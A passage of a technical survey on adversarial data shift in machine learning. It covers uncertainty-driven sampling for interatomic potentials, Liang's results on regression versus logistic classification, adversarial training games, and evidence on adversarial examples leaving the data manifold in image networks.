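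Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, used an adversarial search to choose new training data. They note that adversarial examples in the usual sense are not well defined for regression, because even a slight change to the input changes the true value. Following the gradient of the true loss was not an option either, since the true forces at a new geometry are unknown until someone calculates them. They replaced the unknown error with the disagreement among a committee of models:

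1. Train five neural networks on different splits of the data, from different starting weights.
2. Displace the atoms of a known geometry by small random amounts, then adjust the displacement by gradient ascent to maximize p(x)·σ²(x). Here σ²(x) is the variance of the networks' force predictions, and p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where E(x) is the predicted energy and kT sets how quickly p falls as energy rises.
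3. Calculate the true energy and forces at the new geometry.
4. Add the result to the training data, retrain the networks and repeat.

The factor p(x) keeps the search away from geometries with very high energy, such as atoms jammed together. The networks may disagree strongly about these, but a realistic simulation would never reach them.

The first test of the method used an artificial energy surface with two valleys and training data from only one. The first networks predicted a single valley, but the search reached the second, and later networks reproduced both. Over more than 100 repetitions, choosing points by random displacement gave a final median error two to three times as high as the search did, even though random displacement collected more data.

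The next test was ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of its three hydrogen atoms like an umbrella turning inside out. The researchers started with 78 geometries close to the molecule's resting shape and added 30 adversarial ones per round. The first committee underestimated the energy barrier to this inversion by about 1 kcal/mol, and the second was within 0.25 kcal/mol. The share of simulations that stayed physically plausible rose from zero with the first committee to 83% with the third, compared with 63% for a committee trained on randomly distorted geometries.

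They also rotated two bonds in alanine dipeptide, a small flexible molecule. Here they threw out adversarial geometries with extremely high energy because including them interfered with training. As a result, simulations using the final networks were still unstable when started from such high-energy geometries.

### What disagreement can and cannot detect

The two-covariate example shows why an adversary can use a committee of models without knowing θ*. Suppose gradient descent fits several linear models from different random starting weights. The training data never change the second weight, so each model keeps its starting value c. The variance of the committee's predictions at x is then x2² times the variance of c. The excess loss is also proportional to x2², so moving inputs to increase the variance also increases the excess loss.

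The committee's disagreement can be much smaller than its error. If c varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the committee's spread at x2 = 3 is 0.3, while the actual error is about 3. If every model starts from zero weights, they all make the same predictions and the search finds nothing.

A committee also locates the model's error less precisely than an adversary who knows θ*. In a problem like Liang's simulation, the training data leave 100 dimensions undetermined. If the committee members' starting weights vary equally in all of them, disagreement is equally high in each, even though the true error lies along a single direction. The learner would have to measure along about 100 directions instead of one.

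Real committees have similar problems. Cezar and colleagues found that their committee's spread considerably underestimated its true error, and they warn that all members can make the same wrong prediction. They therefore compare the spread σ with actual error on test data, fit a correction of the form a·σᵇ, and search for geometries with a chosen moderate error instead of the largest disagreement. Actual errors were about twice the target before this correction. The correction brought them close to the target up to about 200 meV/Å (a unit of force), above which it had too few examples to be reliable.

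They used this method to train models of liquid water, starting from a single arrangement of 64 molecules. With Allegro, a data-efficient type of network, all the models ran stable two-nanosecond simulations after about 80 training structures. DeePMD, an older design, needed about 220 or 350, depending on the target error. In an earlier test with 10,000 structures, DeePMD simulations of water stayed stable for only a quarter of a nanosecond on average, but that test used a different reference method, so the comparison is rough. For water inside a porous metal–organic material, the measured properties settled after about 250 structures.

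Calibration can't help much in regions without reference data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) covers graphene, graphite and diamond under strong compression and stretching. As the predictions drifted from the true energies, the committee's spread often grew too slowly to reflect the error. An adversary guided by the committee's disagreement would tend to miss such regions.

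Other comparisons are mixed. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026), a review of more than seventy studies, reports several in which disagreement tracked error only weakly and one, on crystal defects, with rank correlations of 0.88 for energy and 0.70 for forces. Disagreement can't track error exactly, because a large spread means that a large error is possible, and an individual error can still be small by luck. In *Spatially Resolved Uncertainties for Machine Learning Potentials*, Heid, Schörghuber and colleagues (2024) obtained a strong correlation by combining the uncertainties of groups of atoms.

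### Alternatives to a committee

D-optimality needs no committee because it depends only on the inputs. It measures how much a new configuration could increase the determinant of the training inputs. In the running example that determinant is 0, and any input with a nonzero x2 would make it positive, so the criterion flags x2. It would flag x2 even if the true weight of x2 were 0, because it detects missing information rather than error.

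Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test of this criterion on lithium at its melting point. Shapeev, who co-wrote the review, helped develop the method. With about 50 additional DFT calculations, a simulation ran for half a microsecond without failing. Adding a configuration every 100 steps instead took 1,500 calculations, and the simulations still failed after about 150 picoseconds, less than a thousandth as long.

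Researchers have also used uncertainty to steer a simulation instead of changing a geometry directly. In *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023) pushed simulated molecules toward arrangements on which a committee of models disagreed. According to the review, this produced 90 proton transfers within the acetylacetone molecule in half a nanosecond, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

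Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli (2024), in *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables*, also steered simulations toward geometries where the model was uncertain. They developed their method partly because the 2021 method tended to produce geometries that were too distorted or too similar to one another. They used a single network and measured uncertainty as the distance between its internal features for a geometry and those for the training data. Their dataset for alanine dipeptide grew from 100 configurations to fewer than 7,000, compared with 38,000 in earlier work on the same molecule. When they steered by committee disagreement instead, the simulations explored much less. Disagreement was low near the training data but rose so abruptly beyond it that the steering was either too weak to matter or strong enough to end the simulation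 early.

All of these methods depend on an estimate of where the model lacks information. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* (2026) contrasts them with methods that seek varied inputs directly, which are not vulnerable in the same way to a badly calibrated uncertainty estimate.

Chepkasov and colleagues nevertheless find that, for potentials built for one particular system, choosing data actively often reduces the number of reference calculations needed for a given accuracy by about a factor of ten. But they cite at least one case in which random sampling produced a better model, because selection by uncertainty alone had favored extreme or distorted structures.

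Data chosen this way are deliberately unrepresentative, so they are also a poor measure of how well a model will do in use. Ordinary test data, however, can miss failures on rare events. The review describes potentials for 112 materials that had very small test errors but gave qualitatively wrong predictions of rare events for about 9% of them. For copper iodide, the model missed a defect that forms spontaneously, and for another compound it predicted a stable arrangement that does not exist. About 300 more DFT calculations, chosen by a rule that favored uncertainty but penalized implausibly high energies, corrected both errors.

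## Classification: the adversary moves toward confident errors

Liang proves that in classification with logistic loss, the adversary moves inputs toward places where the model is confident and usually wrong, and the labels collected there do not lead the learner to the true parameter. In regression, the adversary instead pushes inputs along the error direction, and a learner who measures outcomes there can correct the model almost completely. Liang calls the regression result a blessing and the classification result a curse. In the two-covariate example, the inputs end up where the theorem predicts, but the learner is harmed less than the word "curse" suggests, at least for one round of learning.

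### Two forces on each input

Two numbers are enough to follow an input's path. Let a = ⟨x, θ0⟩ be the model's score, and let b = ⟨x, θ* − θ0⟩ be the part of the true score that the model misses, so that the true score is a + b. The expected logistic loss at x is log(1 + e^a) − σ(a + b)·a, and its gradient is

∇L(x) = −σ′(a + b)·a·θ* + (σ(a) − σ(a + b))·θ0,

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the sigmoid.

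Suppose the model predicts that y is probably 1, so a is positive. The term with θ* moves the input to where y = 1 is less likely. If the model is overconfident, the term with θ0 raises its score further, which increases the loss from each wrong prediction.

Liang assumes that θ0 is orthogonal to θ* − θ0, as it is for the smallest-norm fit. Each step of the adversary then changes the two numbers by

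a ← a − ησ′(a + b)a + η(σ(a) − σ(a + b)),

b ← b − ηrσ′(a + b)a,

where η = γ‖θ0‖² is a rescaled step size and r = ‖θ* − θ0‖²/‖θ0‖² compares what the model has missed with what it has learned. The theorem also requires small steps, with η below 1/(2(2 + r)).

In the running example, θ0 is (1, 0) and θ* is (1, 1), so a is x1, b is x2, r is 1, and the step size γ must be below 1/6. At the training input (2, 0), both scores are 2 and both probabilities are 88%, so the model is exactly right and the term with θ0 is zero. The slope σ′(2) is 0.105, which makes the other term −0.21 in each coordinate. With γ = 0.1, one step moves the input to about (1.979, −0.021).

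The move is tiny, but x2 was always 0 in training, so the input is now outside the training support. With squared loss, the adversary would not have moved this input.

### The path from (2, 0)

The table shows further steps of the same size along this path. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the input and the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to θ*.

| Steps | Input (x1, x2) | Model's probability that y = 1 | True probability | True probability after rescaling the input to length 1 | Cosine with (1, −1) |
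|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 0.0) | 88% | 88% | 73% | 0.707 |
| 50 | (1.2, −1.4) | 77% | 45% | 47% | 0.997 |
| 100 | (2.0, −3.1) | 88% | 25% | 43% | 0.978 |
| 200 | (5.4, −7.6) | 99.6% | 10% | 44% | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | (43, −48) | over 99.99% | 1.2% | 48% | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | (491, −498) | over 99.99% | 0.1% | 49.8% | 0.99998 |

At first the model becomes less confident, because the force along −θ* lowers x1 as well as x2. After about 43 steps the input crosses the true decision boundary, x1 + x2 = 0, where it points along (1, −1). It then enters the region where y is usually 0. The model still predicts 1 there, so the force along θ0 dominates and the model's confidence climbs.

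Both scores grow without limit, but at very different speeds. Once the model is confidently wrong, σ(a) − σ(a + b) is close to 1, so the force along θ0 adds about η to a at every step. The opposing force settles at 1/(1 + r) of that, which leaves a net gain of ηr/(1 + r) per step, or 0.05 in the example. So a grows in proportion to the number of steps T.

The true score falls much more slowly because the force along −θ* depends on the slope σ′(a + b), and both weaken as a + b falls. The force is barely enough to keep the true score falling when (1 + r)σ′(a + b)a is about 1, which puts a + b near −log((1 + r)a). At step 1,000, a is 43, this estimate gives −4.45, and the actual value is −4.43.

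Liang proves the general version, in which a grows in proportion to T and |a + b| grows no faster than log T. The true score therefore becomes a vanishing share of the input's length, so the input's direction approaches perpendicular to θ*. The cosine between the input and its limiting direction differs from 1 by at most order log²T/T². That difference shrinks by a factor of about 49 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Regression with the same step size would achieve the same reduction in only 11 steps.

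The limiting direction, (1, −1), is therefore one of pure spurious response.

Liang's proof covers only paths that at some point meet an initial condition. The model's score must exceed an unspecified constant, and the true score must be negative and lie in a band that depends on a. With r = 1 and a = 5, for example, the band runs from −2.10 to −1.65. The path in the table enters the band before step 200. Inputs can take many steps to meet this condition, which Liang describes as mild. An input at (10, 0) needs more than 10,000 steps just to reach the decision boundary, because the sigmoid is almost flat where the model is confident and right. An input at the origin never moves.

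Liang simulated the process in the same 200-covariate setting as for regression, with snapshots every 25 steps. The inputs were still noticeably off the predicted directions at step 50 and had roughly converged to them by step 175, compared with step 40 in regression. One reason is that training inputs in 200 dimensions also have components outside the plane of θ0 and θ*, which the adversary never changes. An input therefore aligns only once its part within the plane has grown larger than those components.

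### Why the two losses lead to different places

When a classifier is confident and wrong, its logistic loss is roughly the size of its score. An adversary who can move inputs a long way therefore looks for the highest model score among inputs where the prediction is wrong. The score rises fastest along θ0, but inputs in that direction are ones the model classifies correctly. The best remaining choice is the direction closest to θ0 along which the true score does not rise. To find it, subtract from θ0 its component along θ*, which in the example gives

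(1, 0) − (1/2, 1/2) = (1/2, −1/2).

This is the limiting direction in Liang's theorem. (The argument is a heuristic for why the theorem comes out as it does, not the proof.)

The error direction, by contrast, is nearly harmless for the classifier. At (0, −10) the model's score is 0, so it predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Moving farther along x2 changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Among inputs at distance 10 from the origin, the expected logistic loss is highest near (5.9, −8.1), where it is 5.3, while squared loss is highest at (0, −10) and (0, 10), where it is 101.

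Expected loss includes both the excess loss and a part that even the Bayes-optimal model can't avoid. With squared loss and constant noise, this unavoidable part is 1 everywhere, so the adversary can't increase it by shifting the inputs. With logistic loss, it is the entropy of the true outcome, which rises from near 0 where the outcome is almost certain to 0.69 where both outcomes are equally likely.

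Liang illustrates this with a model that has already learned θ*. With squared loss, the adversary's gradient is zero everywhere and no input moves. With logistic loss, the gradient is −σ′(s)·s·θ*, where s is the true score, so inputs move toward the decision boundary even though the model has no errors to find. If the model in the running example were perfect, (1, 1), the input (2, 0) would first move to (1.979, −0.021), as it does for the learned model (1, 0). The first step away from the training data is therefore only a move toward noisier outcomes. Later, the input stops on the boundary at (1, −1) for the perfect model but continues into the region of confident errors for the learned model.

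An adversary that climbed only the excess loss would leave the training inputs where they are, as in regression, so noise explains why the inputs start moving. If they were first displaced slightly, this adversary would also drive them to confident errors, because the excess loss there grows without limit, while the entropy it ignores never exceeds 0.69. The steep penalty for confident errors therefore explains where the inputs end up.

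The pull toward noise also affects methods that train a model for its worst case. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two possible test distributions. In one the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner who must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 under squared loss gets these expected losses:

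| Prediction | Outcome always 0.1 | Outcome 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Minimizing the worst-case loss selects 0.6, whose loss is 0.03 lower than that of 0.3 on the coin flip but 0.21 higher on the predictable outcome. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead, which selects 0.3. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any candidate achieves on the same distribution. They also construct a case where minimizing regret leads to the arguably worse choice. In that case, one candidate does extremely well on one distribution and badly on the other, so every balanced candidate has high regret on the first.

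### Confident errors or coin flips

Liang calls the shifted data the hardest possible design for the learner, because each label is a coin flip that doesn't depend on the input. This is true only after rescaling every input to length 1, as Liang does here and in regression. Rescaling divides the true score by the input's length. The length grows like T and the true score only like log T, so the rescaled score tends to 0.

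The inputs that the adversary produces are quite different. At step 1,000 of the path in the table, the model gives y = 1 a probability of over 99.99%, when the true probability is 1.2%. The model is almost always wrong on this input, although someone who knew θ* could predict the label almost every time. After rescaling, the same input has a true probability of 48%, so even someone who knew θ* could not do much better than guess.

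Liang considers that the rescaling leaves the qualitative picture unchanged, which is correct for the input's direction but not for the kind of failure to expect. At the unscaled inputs, a team monitoring a deployed classifier would see confident mistakes, which are dangerous but easy to recognize once the true labels arrive. At the rescaled inputs, the team would see moderately confident predictions (about 67% in the example) on outcomes that no model can predict.

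### How much of a curse

The learner responds to the shift as in regression, but with gradient steps on the logistic loss. Liang proves that the learner makes no progress along θ*. If θ1 is the new parameter, the ratio

⟨θ* − θ1, θ*⟩ / ⟨θ* − θ0, θ*⟩

tends to 1 as the number of the adversary's steps and then the number of labels go to infinity. The result holds for any fixed number of learner steps, and the distance between θ1 and θ* does not shrink to zero. The reason is simple. Each gradient step adds a combination of the inputs to the parameter, and all the inputs are now perpendicular to θ*.

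The theorem concerns progress only along θ*, and the learner can still move in the perpendicular direction. It therefore does not fully support Liang's description of the learner in classification as "trapped with no improvement".

The following calculation, which is not in Liang's paper, shows where repeated learner steps lead. Let u be the limiting direction, scaled to length 1. All the inputs are at u or −u, and every label is a coin flip, so with enough labels each step is

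θ ← θ − η(σ(⟨θ, u⟩) − 1/2)u,

where η is now the learner's step size. With a moderate step size, this continues until ⟨θ, u⟩ = 0. The learner has then removed the component of θ0 along u and changed nothing else. Because θ0, θ* and u lie in one plane and u is perpendicular to θ*, what remains is the projection of θ0 onto θ*:

(⟨θ0, θ*⟩ / ‖θ*‖²)·θ*.

Since θ0 is orthogonal to θ* − θ0, the inner product ⟨θ0, θ*⟩ equals ‖θ0‖² and ‖θ*‖² equals (1 + r)‖θ0‖². The limit is therefore

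θ*/(1 + r).

In the running example this is (1/2, 1/2). With a step size of 1, the learner goes from (1, 0) to (0.88, 0.12) after one step and to (0.53, 0.47) after ten.

The new model has the correct decision boundary, x1 + x2 = 0, so it is Bayes-optimal under 0–1 loss at every input. Its scores are all too small by a factor of 1 + r, so only its confidence is wrong. At (1, −3), where the true probability that y = 1 is 12%, the original model predicted 73% and the new one predicts 27%. At (5, −15), where the true probability is about 0.005%, the prediction falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. The distance to θ* also shrinks, from 1 to 0.71, even though the parameter vector's component along θ* is unchanged.

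The new model is less accurate on the original data. At (2, 0) it predicts 73%, whereas the old model's 88% was exactly right. Much of the curse comes from training on the shifted data alone. Fitting the original data requires the first weight to be 1, and fitting the shifted data requires the two weights to be equal, so a learner who fits both sets together recovers (1, 1). The same holds with more covariates, provided the original data determine θ* within the space they span.

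Coin-flip labels still carry information about the weights. In logistic regression, a label at input x carries information σ′(⟨x, θ*⟩)xxᵀ, and σ′ reaches its maximum of 1/4 where the outcome is a coin flip. The rescaled inputs are therefore the best of their length for learning the component of θ* along u, which is zero here, but they are useless for learning the size of θ*. The term "hardest design" fairly describes how hard the labels are to predict, but it understates how much information they carry.

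This conclusion does not depend on the rescaling either. Fitting the expected labels at the unscaled step-1,000 input until convergence, again from θ0, gives weights of about (0.50, 0.55).

### Repeated rounds

Liang analyzes a single round, in which the adversary finishes before the learner responds, and leaves repeated play as an open question. In the running example, the curse appears in the second round. Suppose the learner has reached (1/2, 1/2) and again trains only on the newest data. The model has the right boundary but too little confidence, so there are no confident errors for the adversary to find. The gradient moves every input toward x1 + x2 = 0, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.69. The model correctly predicts 50% there, so the learner's expected gradient is zero. Neither side can improve, although the model's scores are still half as large as they should be.

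Any parameter on that line between (0, 0) and (1, 1) would get stuck in the same way. This extends the earlier observation that a model that has learned nothing can be an equilibrium choice under logistic loss. Liang's theorem does not cover this second round, because the remaining error is now parallel to the learned parameter instead of orthogonal to it.

When examples keep their labels after the adversary shifts their covariates, repeated play between adversary and learner can fail to settle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for linear classifiers with labels of +1 and −1 and the hinge loss, which is zero for predictions that are right by a sufficient margin and grows linearly otherwise. In each round, the adversary shifts every covariate by up to ε in the most damaging direction,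 and the learner refits from scratch.

Consider a covariate that averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, with ε = 0.02. If the model gives it a positive weight, the adversary lowers its average in the positive class to −0.01. Refitting then favors a negative weight, so the adversary raises that average to 0.03, and refitting favors a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on any such covariate never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If there are enough of these covariates and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the model never converges.

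The game still has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives these weak covariates zero weight. In equilibrium, the adversary shifts each weak covariate's average to exactly zero rather than choosing the most damaging shift. The learner then has no reason to give these covariates positive or negative weight.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with one covariate that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones like those above. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on ordinary data and 0% under attack. Substituting the formula for the worst shift into the loss and minimizing that loss directly gave 70% on both. On handwritten zeros and ones, with pixel changes of up to a quarter of the full range, direct minimization reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating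 training. The two methods did about equally well when the learner took only one gradient step per round, but alternating training got worse with each step added to the round. So alternating training fails partly because the learner adapts too fully to the adversary's last move.

The weight flips depend on labels being carried over from the original inputs, which makes the shifted data support the opposite weight. With fresh outcomes, the true relation does not change, and enough varied data would not support reversing a correct weight. These results therefore don't establish that adversarial covariate shift leads to cycles.

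A closer parallel is *dynamic benchmarking*, in which annotators repeatedly collect examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the training data. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes an idealized version where annotators find all the errors and each new model has an error rate of at most ε on the data collected so far. Three rounds followed by a majority vote reduce the error to the order of ε², provided the initial data resemble the target distribution. If ε is 10%, that is on the order of 1%. For some problems, however, no number of further rounds is guaranteed to reduce the error below ε²/8. In simulations on small color photographs and on a language dataset, the error also leveled off above zero, even though the researchers had kept only examples that a single model could classify perfectly.

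Noisy labels make the problem worse in a way that resembles Liang's result. Shirali and colleagues let a share δ of the examples have random labels. No model can predict these labels, so the examples keep turning up among the errors. If δ is larger than ε, they come to make up a substantial share of the collected data for a number of rounds that grows with δ/ε. This mechanism is simpler than gradient ascent because annotators only select examples and never alter them, but the search for high loss again collects examples with unpredictable labels.

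Positive results on repeated play need strong assumptions. In *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games*, Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) let the learner and the input distribution move at the same time, each following its own gradient. They proved that the pair converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium if the payoff, including any penalties, is strongly convex for the learner and strongly concave for the adversary. The dynamics in *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) reach an approximate equilibrium under different convexity and concavity assumptions.

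The concavity condition is hard to meet for regression with squared loss. In the running example, the penalty weight λ had to be above 2 for the adversary's problem to have a maximum. In general the threshold is 2‖θ* − θ‖², and no fixed λ exceeds that for every θ, because ‖θ* − θ‖ can be arbitrarily large. The learner's objective also isn't strongly convex when the inputs don't span the whole space. Adding a penalty on the model's weights makes it strongly convex, but moves the equilibrium away from θ*.

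### Beyond linear models

Liang also leaves nonlinear models open. The proof works because two scores describe everything relevant about an input, and the directions θ0 and θ* stay the same as the input moves. In a neural network, the direction in which the score rises depends on the input, so no such pair of scores exists. ReLU classifiers do become nearly certain far from their training data, so they have regions of confident error wherever the favored class is wrong. The linear theorem doesn't establish whether an adversary who follows the gradient would reach those regions, or by what route.

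Even with fixed inputs, proofs about training dynamics cover only very small cases. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a minimal network trained by gradient descent on two examples, −1 labeled −1 and 1 labeled 1. The network approaches the decision boundary that is most robust to changes in the inputs, but the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

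## Small perturbations that leave the data: evidence from trained networks

Liang's theorems cover linear models and adversaries who can move inputs a long way, but trained neural networks often fail after changes too small for a person to see. One explanation is that these small changes also move inputs into regions without data. Many researchers think natural images lie near a *data manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Training images would then give a network no information about directions that leave the surface.

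Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, with changes small enough that the original label is usually still correct.

### Random weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that missing data can make a network fragile. Inputs have d coordinates, but the training inputs all lie in a flat subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ is the number of directions in which they never vary. The network has m hidden ReLU units,

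N(x) = u₁·ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + u_m·ReLU(⟨w_m, x⟩),

and the sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. The entries of each hidden weight vector w_i start as random normal numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight u_i is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, while gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights.

Training never changes the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace, just as it never changes the second weight in the two-covariate example, but here that part starts at a random value instead of 0. It has no effect on the prediction for inputs in the subspace, but it does affect the prediction for inputs outside it.

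Take an input x0 in the subspace, and let k be the number of hidden units that are active there. The gradient of N perpendicular to the subspace is the sum of the active units' leftover vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Because the vectors are random, they partly cancel, and the sum has a typical length of √(kℓ/(md)). With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

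For example, suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates, the data occupy 32 dimensions and half the units are active. Then ℓ is 752, the lower bound is 0.49 and the typical length is 0.69. If N(x0) is 3 (95% confidence) and the gradient stays the same, moving about 4 units off the subspace brings the output to zero. That is about 15% of the length of an input whose coordinates are each about 1 in size, which is 28.

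The gradient may change as the input moves, because hidden units switch on and off. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that a label-changing perturbation exists. They construct its direction by summing the leftover vectors of all units with negative output weights and subtracting those of all units with positive ones. Moving in this direction increases the activation of units that lower N and decreases the activation of units that raise it, so N falls. Moving the opposite way raises N. The same line therefore works for every input in the subspace, with only the distance and sign varying between inputs.

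The required distance is at most 8√2·|N(x0)|·(m/k′)·√(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. This theorem is much weaker in practice than the one about gradients. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, that allows at most three hidden units, and a network with 100 units would need about 64,000 unused dimensions. The bound is also loose. If |N(x0)| is 1 and k′ is a quarter of m, the bound is 46, which is longer than the input. It becomes informative only in much higher dimensions, where inputs are longer but the bound barely changes.

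Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of the proof, and their experiments support this. They trained two-layer and five-layer networks, with 100 units per layer, on seven points along a line in the plane. In both cases, the decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line.

### What smaller starting weights can fix

The fragility in this proof is spurious response, because the model responds to directions that the data never cover and the class is assumed not to depend on them. In Liang's linear case, the fragility is unlearned signal, because the model ignores an uncovered direction that matters. The cases differ because a model that starts from zero weights ignores directions the data never cover, while one that starts from random weights responds to them arbitrarily.

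Smaller starting weights therefore reduce the gradient off the subspace. If their standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, this gradient is very likely to be at most β√(2kℓ/m). Choosing β = 1/(d√2) lowers this bound to 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 coordinates. An L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, has a similar effect. With learning rate η, each training step multiplies the part of the weights off the subspace by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, 37% of its size remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000.

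Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, which they had first reduced to 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased the size of the perturbation needed to change the label in directions perpendicular to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on the size needed within it.

It also doesn't reduce the error from unlearned signal. In the two-covariate example, a model (1, c) has excess loss (1 − c)²x2². If c keeps a random starting value with mean 0 and variance s², the average excess loss is (1 + s²)x2². Making s smaller shrinks only the s² term. That may be enough for photographs, because most perturbations that leave the data are meaningless to people.

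Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect of leftover weights disappears if training runs to convergence. When a network can classify all its training data correctly, logistic loss makes the trained weights grow without limit while the leftover ones stay the same size. The outputs on the data grow too, so an attack has to move an input ever farther to reverse them. This growth is very slow because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, and Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in practice.

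One proposed cause of fragility remains after training has converged. In this model, the data form clusters, each shifted slightly off the common subspace in a random direction, and the network learns these shifts. The more unused dimensions there are, the smaller the attack needed. If the attack is limited by its largest change to any one coordinate, the size needed goes to zero as the number of unused dimensions grows. Needlessly high image resolution would then make a classifier more fragile. The shifts also occur in test data, so the fragility here comes from learning a weak but real clue to the class.

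### Do attacks leave the data?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) had measured the direction of attacks before these proofs, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing *codimension*, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the data. They then measured the angle between each attack and the *normal space*, which contains all directions perpendicular to the circle at the attacked point. The right-hand column, which is not from their paper, gives the share for randomly chosen directions.

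| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 500, the attacks are slightly less perpendicular to the data than random directions are. At codimension 1, they are far more perpendicular than random directions, but the only normal direction there runs from one circle toward the other, where the class changes. The angles are therefore weak evidence that attacks favor directions without data. A stronger result is that the networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose, although the circles stayed the same.

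Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that the decision boundary moves close to the whole data manifold in the first phase of training, then forms shallow dimples in the second phase that put each training image on the correct side. They saw both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This only modestly supports the first phase, because the distance was small from the start.

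They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. To approximate the manifold around each image, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The table gives the average distance needed to change the predicted class, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

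| Images | Manifold dimensions | Pixel values | Attack off the manifold | Attack along the manifold | Along the manifold, if equally sensitive in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column shows the value expected from a network with no preference for either kind of direction, which is the square root of the number of pixel values divided by the number of manifold dimensions. The measured values are of similar size, so attacks seem to leave the manifold mainly because almost every direction does. Responding to those directions is still a defect, since a good classifier would hardly do so.

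The manifold in these experiments is a rough approximation. On all three datasets, the reconstructed image was on average farther from the original than a typical adversarial example was. Still, perturbations along the manifold changed what the picture showed, for example by shortening an airplane's wings until it looked more like a bird, whereas perturbations off the manifold resembled noise.

### What a network accepts as a cat

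Another approach is to look for everything that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not it resembles a photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled these inputs as follows:

1. Start with random noise, drawing each pixel value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen class, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
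3. Repeat until the network gives the class a probability above 90%.

They measured how widely the resulting images spread with the *participation ratio*,

(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along their jth principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and it equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. An estimate from distances between neighboring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was larger on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, accepted an equally wide range of images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string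 of gibberish. Samples from these networks look like noise to a person.

The participation ratio of 3,060 partly reflects the method, since a million images of unaltered noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. An ordinary network classifies noise as a cat after so small a change that the samples keep almost all of their original variation. The experiment therefore shows that almost any noise image lies close to images the network classifies as a cat, but the ratio mostly measures variation in the starting noise. The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People recognize cats in drawings and grainy pictures, so the set of images they would accept is larger than the set of photographs.

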